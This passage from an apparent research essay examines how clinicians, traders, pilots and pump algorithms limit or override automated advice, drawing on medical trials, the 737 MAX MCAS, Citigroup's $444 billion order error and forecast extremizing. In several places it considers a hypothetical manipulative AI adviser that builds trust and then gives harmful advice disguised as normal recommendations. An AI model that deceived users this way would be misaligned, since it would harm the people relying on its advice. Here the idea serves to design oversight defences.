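A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe in practice and doctors behaved the same way, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would block about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the advice they blocked would be safe. The harm from blocking safe advice would depend on whether it was better than the doctors' own plans, which the experiment did not measure.

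The doctors' own prescriptions were less reassuring than their answers about stopping the machine. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Since the unsafe noradrenaline doses were much further from what the doctors had planned, a similar weight produced a bigger shift. Doctors changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. (For fluid, they changed the dose less after unsafe advice, by 40 milliliters an hour compared with 80.)

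*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on 19 of the doctors, reports that a doctor's noradrenaline dose before seeing any advice was typically 0.04 away from the group's average. The average shift after unsafe advice was 0.08, twice that ordinary difference of opinion. After seeing the advice, the doctors' doses were still 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones. Dividing each shift by the sum of the shift and the remaining distance gives a rough weight of 0.08/0.38 ≈ 0.21 for unsafe advice and 0.01/0.05 = 0.20 for safe advice.

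So the doctors discounted the advice by about the same proportion, however extreme it was. Most would have refused to let the machine give a dangerous dose, but on average they still moved their own prescriptions some way toward it. A cap of 0.02 on changes to the noradrenaline dose would have cut the average shift after unsafe advice by at least three-quarters. It would probably have had little effect on the response to safe advice, though a patient who needed a much larger dose would have received too little.

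Escalation also gave some protection, because the doctors who moved furthest toward unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, in 57% after an unsafe recommendation and in 36% after a safe one. Junior doctors asked more often than senior doctors (70% compared with 28%). In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe treatment they had intended to stop.

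The doctors seem to have recognized unsafe advice mainly because the dose itself looked wrong. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, compared with 704). They did not look noticeably more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to work out what had gone wrong. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a real difference in how much they used the explanations.

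This is encouraging for a rule that gets stricter when advice is unusual, because the doctors' best clue was apparently how far a dose was from the expected one. But Festor and colleagues had designed the unsafe doses to look inappropriate to most clinicians, so we can infer little from the 83% figure about how doctors would respond to harmful advice that looks normal.

### Improving on poor advice

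Doctors can also benefit from a recommendation without following it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments for each patient. Five experts had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating.

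The AI compared each patient with the 100 most similar cases in hospital records and favored treatments that had been followed by fewer deaths. When the researchers tested it on the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but no better, and possibly worse, in complex cases.

Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, and also decided one case without any.

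| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have done by following it. This shows that they could use advice much worse than their own judgment without performing as badly as the advice. Their lead over physicians without advice could be due to chance, so the experiment does not prove that the AI helped them.

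Part of the explanation is that physicians adapted poor recommendations. For instance, they often accepted the AI's plan for fluid but changed its plan for drugs that raise blood pressure. The possible treatments formed a grid, with fluid on one axis and these drugs on the other. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it, and the increase was about the same for good and poor advice. But when the recommendation was poor, they chose a neighboring treatment on the grid in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, they chose a neighboring treatment less often than physicians without advice. With poor advice, neighboring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

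Counting how often clinicians followed or overrode advice would miss this. So would treating any movement toward bad advice as harm, because a recommendation can be wrong overall and still move a clinician's decision in a useful direction.

Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments also wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient. One said, "I felt like someone else was watching over me". A cap need not remove this benefit. A buyer who may add no more than 20 units to an order can still ask why the adviser recommends 300, and discover the promotion that everyone else forgot.

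Physicians who saw several options tended to pick one of them whether the options were good or poor, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less direct advice to protect physicians' independence. Some physicians were frustrated that the AI suggested conflicting treatments with similar confidence. Giving a buyer three AI-generated orders to choose from may therefore be no safer than giving one.

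### Wrong suggestions that look ordinary

Experienced specialists can do badly when a wrong suggestion doesn't stand out. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

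| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* makes clear that the 82.3% is how often very experienced radiologists were right when the AI's suggestion was also right, not their accuracy without AI. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones.

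The very experienced radiologists accepted much more bad advice than the London doctors did. One likely reason is that an extreme dose looks strange, while a wrong BI-RADS category is an ordinary category given to the wrong case. The 10 correct suggestions at the start may also have led the radiologists to trust the later ones. A manipulator can build trust the same way before lying, so this experiment is closer to deliberate manipulation than most medical studies are. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers, so the figures do not show how often doctors accept bad advice in practice.

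Two smaller experiments suggest that experience can give more protection than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. When the AI falsely marked a bulge, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI advice nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on breast cancers but did not reduce advanced residents' accuracy.

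Doctors trained in AI literacy can still be misled by AI errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

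An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag something. Sánchez reports an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. There were few readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the size of the drop is worrying. Capping the AI's recommendations could not have prevented it, because the AI made none for these cancers.

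### When clinicians ignore good advice

Doctors can lose a lot of diagnostic accuracy by resisting good AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex diagnostic cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One proposed explanation is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this.

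A much larger trial, with real patients, took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda uses a system called AI Consult, which reviews a patient's record while the clinician fills it in. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes the system's three signals. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means moderate concerns that the clinician can choose to read. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can then disregard it.

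Penda designed the three levels to limit alert fatigue. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed the standard. It then compared clinicians with and without the system across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts, as the share of visits in which they initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

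*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, which used GPT-4o. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral.

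The officers followed 19.5% of these alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged 716 of their responses (71.6%) unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases in which officers followed the alert fully, officers followed the advice only partly or not at all in the other 521. Their main mistake was therefore probably giving good advice too little weight.

It is unclear whether ignoring the advice harmed patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Nearly all patients did well in both groups, which made a small benefit hard to detect. The trial also cannot show how patients would have done if officers had always followed the advice.

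An override rate means little by itself. The Alabama prescribers overrode 98.9% of their alerts, and many of those overrides were probably right. The Kenyan officers completely ignored fewer than a quarter of their red alerts, but the panel thought most of their responses were wrong. A company that wants to know whether its staff are discounting AI advice sensibly has to check samples of both the advice they rejected and the advice they accepted.

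### The right to disregard advice

Laws in the US and the EU protect a professional's ability to question AI advice. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations rather than rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them disregard, override or reverse the output, though this requirement does not apply yet.

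Any human limit on AI advice needs such rules, but they don't ensure that people use their freedom to override it well. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could have rejected every wrong suggestion. The London doctors had explanations on the screen but apparently made little extra use of them when the advice was dangerous.

Liability can also push doctors toward or away from AI advice. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sánchez supports a proposal that doctors record their reasons for accepting or rejecting AI advice. The Alabama alerts suggest that a menu of standard reasons would not be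 enough, because busy people select any option that lets them continue.

### What carries over to manipulation?

Clinicians can examine the patient, an advantage that many people who take AI advice lack. The London doctors examined the patient and chose a dose before they saw the AI's recommendation, which gave them a baseline that the AI had not influenced. A retailer cannot examine next month's customers, but its buyer can likewise write down an order before opening the adviser's message.

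This baseline is only as good as the buyer's skill, which may decline if the AI does most of the work. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the colon. After their clinics introduced an AI to help, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, so other factors could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a company that relies on human overrides needs its staff to keep making some decisions without AI.

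The more important difference is that most errors by medical software are accidental. An allergy database isn't designed to hide its mistakes, so some of them will be as obvious as a tenfold overdose. A manipulator would avoid obvious errors and choose recommendations that serve its own aim but look as normal as a wrong BI-RADS category. The London doctors' success in stopping 83% of unsafe advice therefore probably overstates how well people would do against an adviser that is trying to mislead them. For harmful advice that looks normal, the 45.5% accuracy of very experienced radiologists is a better guide, and a cap would limit the damage only if even a normal-looking decision can be broken into smaller steps.

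## How have hard limits on a single input worked in aircraft, trading and insulin pumps?

Some machines have fixed limits that apply whether or not anyone checks their output. A flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX stayed within its limit on each command and still helped cause two crashes. Controls at Citigroup's London securities business blocked more than half of a mistaken $444 billion order but let the rest through. Automated insulin pumps, which limit both each dose and the total, have worked better.

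### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In a few unusual situations, such as near a stall, the engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air rose above a threshold, according to a review of the aircraft by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020).

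Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors are fragile because they stick out near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The US House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, cites at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at higher speeds and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds in March 2016. Because the stabilizer has less effect at lower speeds, Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The higher limit allowed one false reading to move the stabilizer about four times as far.

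The limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Each command moved the stabilizer a set amount from its current position. If the pilots used an electric switch to bring the nose back up, releasing the switch reset MCAS, which would push the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse 1 degree before releasing the switch, then after three rounds the stabilizer is 4.5 degrees from where it started, although no command exceeded the limit. The pilots' corrections also restarted the process. A cap measured from last week's order would likewise let repeated changes add up.

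Boeing's engineers had noticed both problems. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the stabilizer. When an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague thought it wasn't, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". At a meeting two days later, participants decided that faulty sensor readings did not require a redesign.

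Boeing relied on the pilots to catch any malfunction. They could counter MCAS with the electric switches or turn it off with another pair, and Boeing assumed they would react to an unwanted activation within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out. Boeing made that request a few hours after its managers approved the larger limit, and the FAA official who agreed did not know about the change.

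On October 29, 2018, a badly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same problem, switched MCAS off and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the fault and ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure. Four months later, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. A faulty sensor also set off several other cockpit warnings at once, which made it harder for pilots to recognize what was wrong.

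### What the redesign changed

The redesigned MCAS can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, but Boeing changed the conditions under which it operates. The software now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. This works even though the software cannot identify the faulty sensor, because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

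If the sensors roughly agree, the software takes the median of three numbers: the two readings and its own previous result. This smooths out a reading that jumps up and down.

MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Pilots can interrupt it, but this no longer resets its 2.5-degree limit on stabilizer movement. The limit resets only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold.

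Another limit covers repeated activations. The software compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated, and shuts MCAS off if the difference reaches a set value. Boeing chose that value so that even if MCAS activates in error, pilots can always keep the aircraft level using only the control column.

The limits on MCAS still leave some gaps. The software resets its reference position after five minutes of manual flight below the threshold, or one minute on autopilot, so MCAS would have a new allowance if a fault returned after that. MCAS also keeps operating on one sensor if the system detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could make only one movement of up to 2.5 degrees if that happened.

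Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refueling tanker. According to the House Transportation Committee, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system had separate boxes for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks.

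Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order through each of the company's controls.

The trader checked the total, but the field they looked at multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed that was down. The system used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

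The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, which no trader could override. The rest were soft warnings. The soft warning for baskets (groups of orders placed together) worth more than $100 million was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price data it showed only that the basket's value could not be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A final pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

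| Control | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings | $0 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | $0 | $196 billion |
| Rejection by the execution system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

(The gap of about $1.4 billion in the last row matches the value of the shares sold before the trader canceled the orders.)

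The hard blocks worked as designed. They canceled any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 of the 349 orders. But a limit of $2 billion on each of 349 stocks allows a basket of almost $700 billion, and London had no hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and in May 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have canceled every order.

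The remaining orders went to an algorithm that divides large orders into small pieces and trades them over the day. While it was selling, other controls suspended 242 of the orders. One of these controls stopped trading in any stock whose price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control would have suspended more of the orders if the limit had still been 5%.

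The teams responsible for monitoring the trades did not catch the mistake in time. The team that normally monitored them was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on, and was meanwhile searching the news for why European markets were falling. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts it should have shown, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the orders.

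The trader spotted the error in a risk report at 9:07 and canceled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after trading began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. It had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm, largely because the algorithm spread the sales over the day and other controls suspended orders.

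Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price limit to 5%. These limits would stop a repeat of the same mistake, but many smaller ones could still get through. A $3.9 billion basket would be within the new limit, although it is 67 times what the trader meant to sell.

### Insulin pumps

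People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin can make glucose dangerously low within hours, and nobody can remove a dose once the pump delivers it. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, and a complete lack can become life-threatening much sooner. Automated systems read a glucose sensor about every five minutes and adjust the pump.

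Control-IQ, an algorithm from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, uses shrinkage, a cap and a cumulative limit together. Its baseline is the background rate of insulin that the user has programmed, which it raises or lowers as it predicts changes in glucose. It can also add a correction dose when it predicts a high level, but it gives only 60% of the correction it calculates, never more than 6 units at a time and at most once an hour. If it calculates that the user needs 5 units, it gives 3. If it calculates 15, the cap reduces the dose from 9 units to 6.

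The pump also pauses delivery for at least five minutes if it has delivered half of the user's usual daily insulin within two hours. Users cannot raise the 6-unit limit on automatic corrections, but they can give themselves a larger dose. When an earlier system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, had delivered insulin at its maximum rate for several hours, it prompted the user to check their glucose with a finger-prick test.

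Like the original MCAS, these pumps usually depend on one sensor, so a falsely high reading can cause an unnecessary dose. The limits restrict how much insulin the pump can add before the sensor recovers or the user notices.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in a six-month trial of 168 people, reported in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. The comparison group used a pump and a glucose sensor without the automation. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Control-IQ users also spent about 13 fewer minutes a day with low glucose, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin,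 after the tube that delivers insulin failed.

Control-IQ users were still outside the target range 29% of the time, nearly always because their glucose was too high. The limits may have caused some of this, but glucose would often be high even without them because insulin works slowly and people misjudge their meals. Everyone in the trial's automated group had the same limits, so the trial cannot show how much high glucose the limits caused.

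### Warnings, blocks and totals

| | Original MCAS | Citigroup's order system | Control-IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One angle sensor | A number typed by a trader | One glucose sensor |
| Baseline | The pilots' stabilizer setting | The intended $58 million sale, unknown to the system | The programmed background rate |
| Limit on one step | 2.5 degrees | $2 billion or 200 million shares per stock | 6 units per automatic correction |
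| Limit on the total | None | None that a trader could not override | Half the usual daily insulin in two hours |
| Who could get past the limit | Nobody, but each correction by the pilots reset it | The trader, for soft warnings only | The user, by giving a dose by hand |
| Result | Two crashes | $1.4 billion sold by mistake | Less low glucose, with some high glucose remaining |

At Citigroup, hard blocks stopped $248 billion, but hundreds of soft warnings and a final confirmation stopped nothing. Much like the drug alerts that doctors click away, the warnings failed because one important message was lost among hundreds of others. MCAS also depended on people responding correctly to a confusing set of warnings, which only one of three crews did. After the crashes, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots react to a failure of the stabilizer system.

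Blocks also have drawbacks. One hospital's hard stop delayed treatment for four patients. Blocks are easiest to justify when the blocked action can safely wait. A trader whose order is too large can check it and resubmit it a few minutes later, though the price may have moved. Control-IQ can give another correction after an hour. MCAS cannot usefully act later, because its help matters only during the maneuver, but the aircraft can do without it. In each case, doing too little for a while is usually much less dangerous than doing far too much.

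A limit on the size of each step works only if it is hard to take many steps. MCAS's limit failed because the system could repeat a command, and the limit on single stocks didn't stop Citigroup's basket because the basket contained hundreds of them. People also split up orders on purpose. In 2018, a European exchange rejected a Citigroup order for about 3.5 million shares because it was worth more than €20 million. According to the PRA, staff divided it into two smaller orders and resubmitted them. The exchange accepted the first, for 2 million shares. A matching order to sell the shares had also failed, which staff noticed too late. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price and cost the company $2.7 million.

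Limits can also loosen over time. Boeing raised its limit to improve handling at low speeds, and Citigroup raised its price limit to cope with the pandemic. Both had a good reason, but neither properly reconsidered what a mistake could do under the new limit. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on trade size 985 times in about a year without the approval that company policy required, which made it closer to a soft warning than a hard block.

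None of these limits faced an intelligent adversary. The aircraft sensor was badly calibrated, and the trader was trying to sell the right amount. Someone misusing the redesigned MCAS could feed it two false readings that agreed, and someone misusing Citigroup's system could keep each basket just below $4 billion. Checks for disagreement or unusual size would miss both. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer would still apply, but Citigroup's new block covers only one basket at a time, so an attacker could send another.

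## What is lost when an extreme recommendation is right?

With an insulin pump, too little insulin is usually a safer mistake than too much, but in other decisions the missed opportunity is the bigger risk. Whether to limit extreme recommendations depends on how often they are right, how much benefit they would bring, and how fast the damage grows as decisions become more extreme.

### When does following part of the advice pay?

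Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a retailer order 400 units instead of 100. The 300 extra units will earn G = $10,000 if the adviser is right and lose L = $20,000 if it is wrong. Let q be the chance that it is right, and f the share of the 300 units that the retailer orders. If profit and loss both grow in proportion to the order, the expected gain is

fqG − f(1 − q)L = f × [qG − (1 − q)L].

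With q = 0.6, the bracket is $6,000 − $8,000 = −$2,000. Every extra unit loses money on average, so the retailer should ignore the advice. As before, following it partway is never best when profit and loss are proportional to the number of extra units.

The answer changes if harm grows faster than the order, as when unsold units overflow the warehouse. If the loss grows with the square of the shift, the expected gain is fqG − f²(1 − q)L, which is highest at

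f = qG / (2(1 − q)L).

With the same numbers, f is 0.375, so the retailer should order about 112 extra units. Its expected gain is then $1,125, compared with an expected loss of $2,000 if it accepts the full recommendation.

| Chance the adviser is right | Best share to follow | Gain at the best share | Gain at a share of 0.375 | Gain from full acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.11 | $161 | −$844 | −$11,000 |
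| 60% | 0.375 | $1,125 | $1,125 | −$2,000 |
| 80% | 1 | $4,000 | $2,438 | $4,000 |
| 90% | 1 | $7,000 | $3,094 | $7,000 |

A limit designed for an adviser that is right 60% of the time wastes about $3,900 per recommendation if the adviser is actually right 90% of the time. Fully trusting an adviser that is right only 30% of the time costs even more.

This kind of harm also favors a cap over shrinkage. Suppose the adviser is right with probability q, each extra unit earns g when it is right, and a shift of s units costs hs² when it is wrong. The best shift is then qg/(2(1 − q)h), which doesn't depend on the size of the recommendation. The retailer should add 112 units whether the adviser recommends 400 or 600, and should follow a recommendation of 150 completely. This holds only if q is the same for large and small recommendations, which it often won't be.

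### When nobody knows how often the adviser is right

Not knowing q isn't enough to justify a cap. If the retailer thinks q is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the average is 60%. When profit and loss are proportional to the order, the best response depends only on that average, so it is still all or nothing.

A manipulator chooses when to be wrong, so averages from past recommendations don't apply to its next one. One cautious approach is to minimize the largest possible *regret*, the shortfall from what the retailer could have earned with hindsight. In the proportional case, the regret is (1 − f) × $10,000 if the advice is right and f × $20,000 if it is wrong. The two are equal at f = 1/3, where the largest regret is $6,667, compared with $10,000 for ignoring the advice and $20,000 for following it fully. If harm grows with the square of the shift, the best share is one half and the largest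 regret is $5,000.

A partial limit can make sense against a manipulator even when it would never be best against an adviser with a known error rate. With an honest adviser, though, it loses a lot of good advice. Letting the adviser earn influence reduces this loss over time, but Resnick and Sami's proof shows that some of it is unavoidable.

### Averages of forecasts are often too timid

A single AI model is often overconfident, but an average of several forecasts is often underconfident. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why. Somebody who ought to say 98% can err upward by only 2 points but downward by many more, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Forecasters also stay moderate because each knows how much information they lack, even though the group as a whole has more than any member.

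According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), how far an average forecast should be moved toward 0% or 100% depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Suppose a jump in demand is initially as likely as not, and two forecasters each find independent evidence that favors it by 4 to 1. Each forecasts 80%, so their average is also 80%. But the combined evidence favors the jump by 16 to 1, which makes it 94% likely. If both had drawn their evidence from the same news story, 80% would be correct.

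The usual correction for timid forecasts, *extremizing*, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant greater than 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, uses √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On 498 questions about real events, this improved the Brier score of an average of ten AI forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A panel of people with outstanding forecasting records scored 0.1110 without the correction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports similar timidity in AI models that were shown prediction market prices. The models usually gave the eventual winner a lower probability than the prices implied, even when the prices implied near certainty.

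A newer test had the opposite result. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same type of correction to forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 1,587 recent questions, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. A standard shrinkage method improved it by 0.9%. The test seems to have started from one forecast per question instead of an average of ten, which may be why there was no underconfidence to correct.

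Reading the forecaster's reasoning helped much more. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, such as the chances that a candidate wins by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and to resolve contradictions. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the small model was given the probabilities without the reasoning. A buyer might likewise learn more from the adviser's reasons than from any formula for adjusting its number, as long as the adviser isn't inventing the reasons.

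Extremizing also needs care with rare events, because a more extreme forecast isn't always one closer to 0 or 1. Say demand jumps in 5% of weeks, and two forecasters with separate evidence both put the chance at 20% this week. Each has evidence favoring a jump by nearly 5 to 1, and combining the evidence gives a chance of about 54%. Pushing their 20% toward zero would hide a warning that deserves attention. The retailer also has to establish that the forecasters are independent before extremizing their forecasts.

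### Hurricane Melissa

On October 23, 2025, Melissa was a lopsided tropical storm in the Caribbean with winds of 45 mph. Google DeepMind's AI weather model produces 50 versions of each forecast, and in all 50 Melissa became a major hurricane. The US National Hurricane Center accepted this and predicted 145 mph winds within four days (*Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10*, 2025). Some physics-based hurricane models predicted even stronger winds, so the AI forecast was extreme compared with the storm's state at the time but not with the other forecasts.

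By the morning of October 25, about 40 of the 50 versions showed Melissa reaching Category 5, the highest category, with winds of at least 157 mph. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, predicted a peak of 155 mph. He wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the storm's path was uncertain.

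Six hours later, when Melissa's winds were still only 90 mph, he raised the forecast to 160 mph. In the meantime, satellite and radar images had shown an eye starting to form, and a new run of one of the physics-based models had also predicted a Category 5 hurricane, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025).

Papin's wait for more evidence about the number probably did little harm, because it did not delay the warning. Forecasters had already told Jamaica in the morning bulletin to expect a hurricane near the top of Category 4 and to finish all preparations that day. In the afternoon bulletin, they noted that the two categories differ very little in overall impact.

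Melissa hit Jamaica on October 28 with winds of about 185 mph. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) gives a peak of 190 mph and 95 deaths across the region, 45 of them in Jamaica. Even the bold forecast was 30 mph too low at the peak, and a rule that pulled forecasts toward what tropical storms usually do would have increased the error.

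Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) puts the model's confidence in a Category 5 landfall at 80% five days ahead and near 100% three days ahead. Papin's count a little under three days ahead was still about 80%, and it was for Category 5 at the storm's peak rather than at landfall. But the bulletins do confirm that the model mattered, since forecasters repeatedly justified leaning toward it by its performance earlier in the season.

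Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, reports that the forecasters' official predictions of Melissa's strength had smaller errors than any model's up to four days ahead, while DeepMind's model did best on the storm's path.

One success is weak evidence of how often extreme forecasts come true, and the whole season is better evidence. The center's *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compares forecasts with positions and wind speeds reconstructed after each storm. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts of storms' paths up to three days ahead. It was also the best model for wind speed, though the official forecasts beat it at 12 and 96 hours and were about equal at other times. Official wind forecasts four and five days ahead tended to be too low. Official forecasts were sometimes too high as well.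 For example, they predicted that a storm called Jerry would strengthen, and it didn't.

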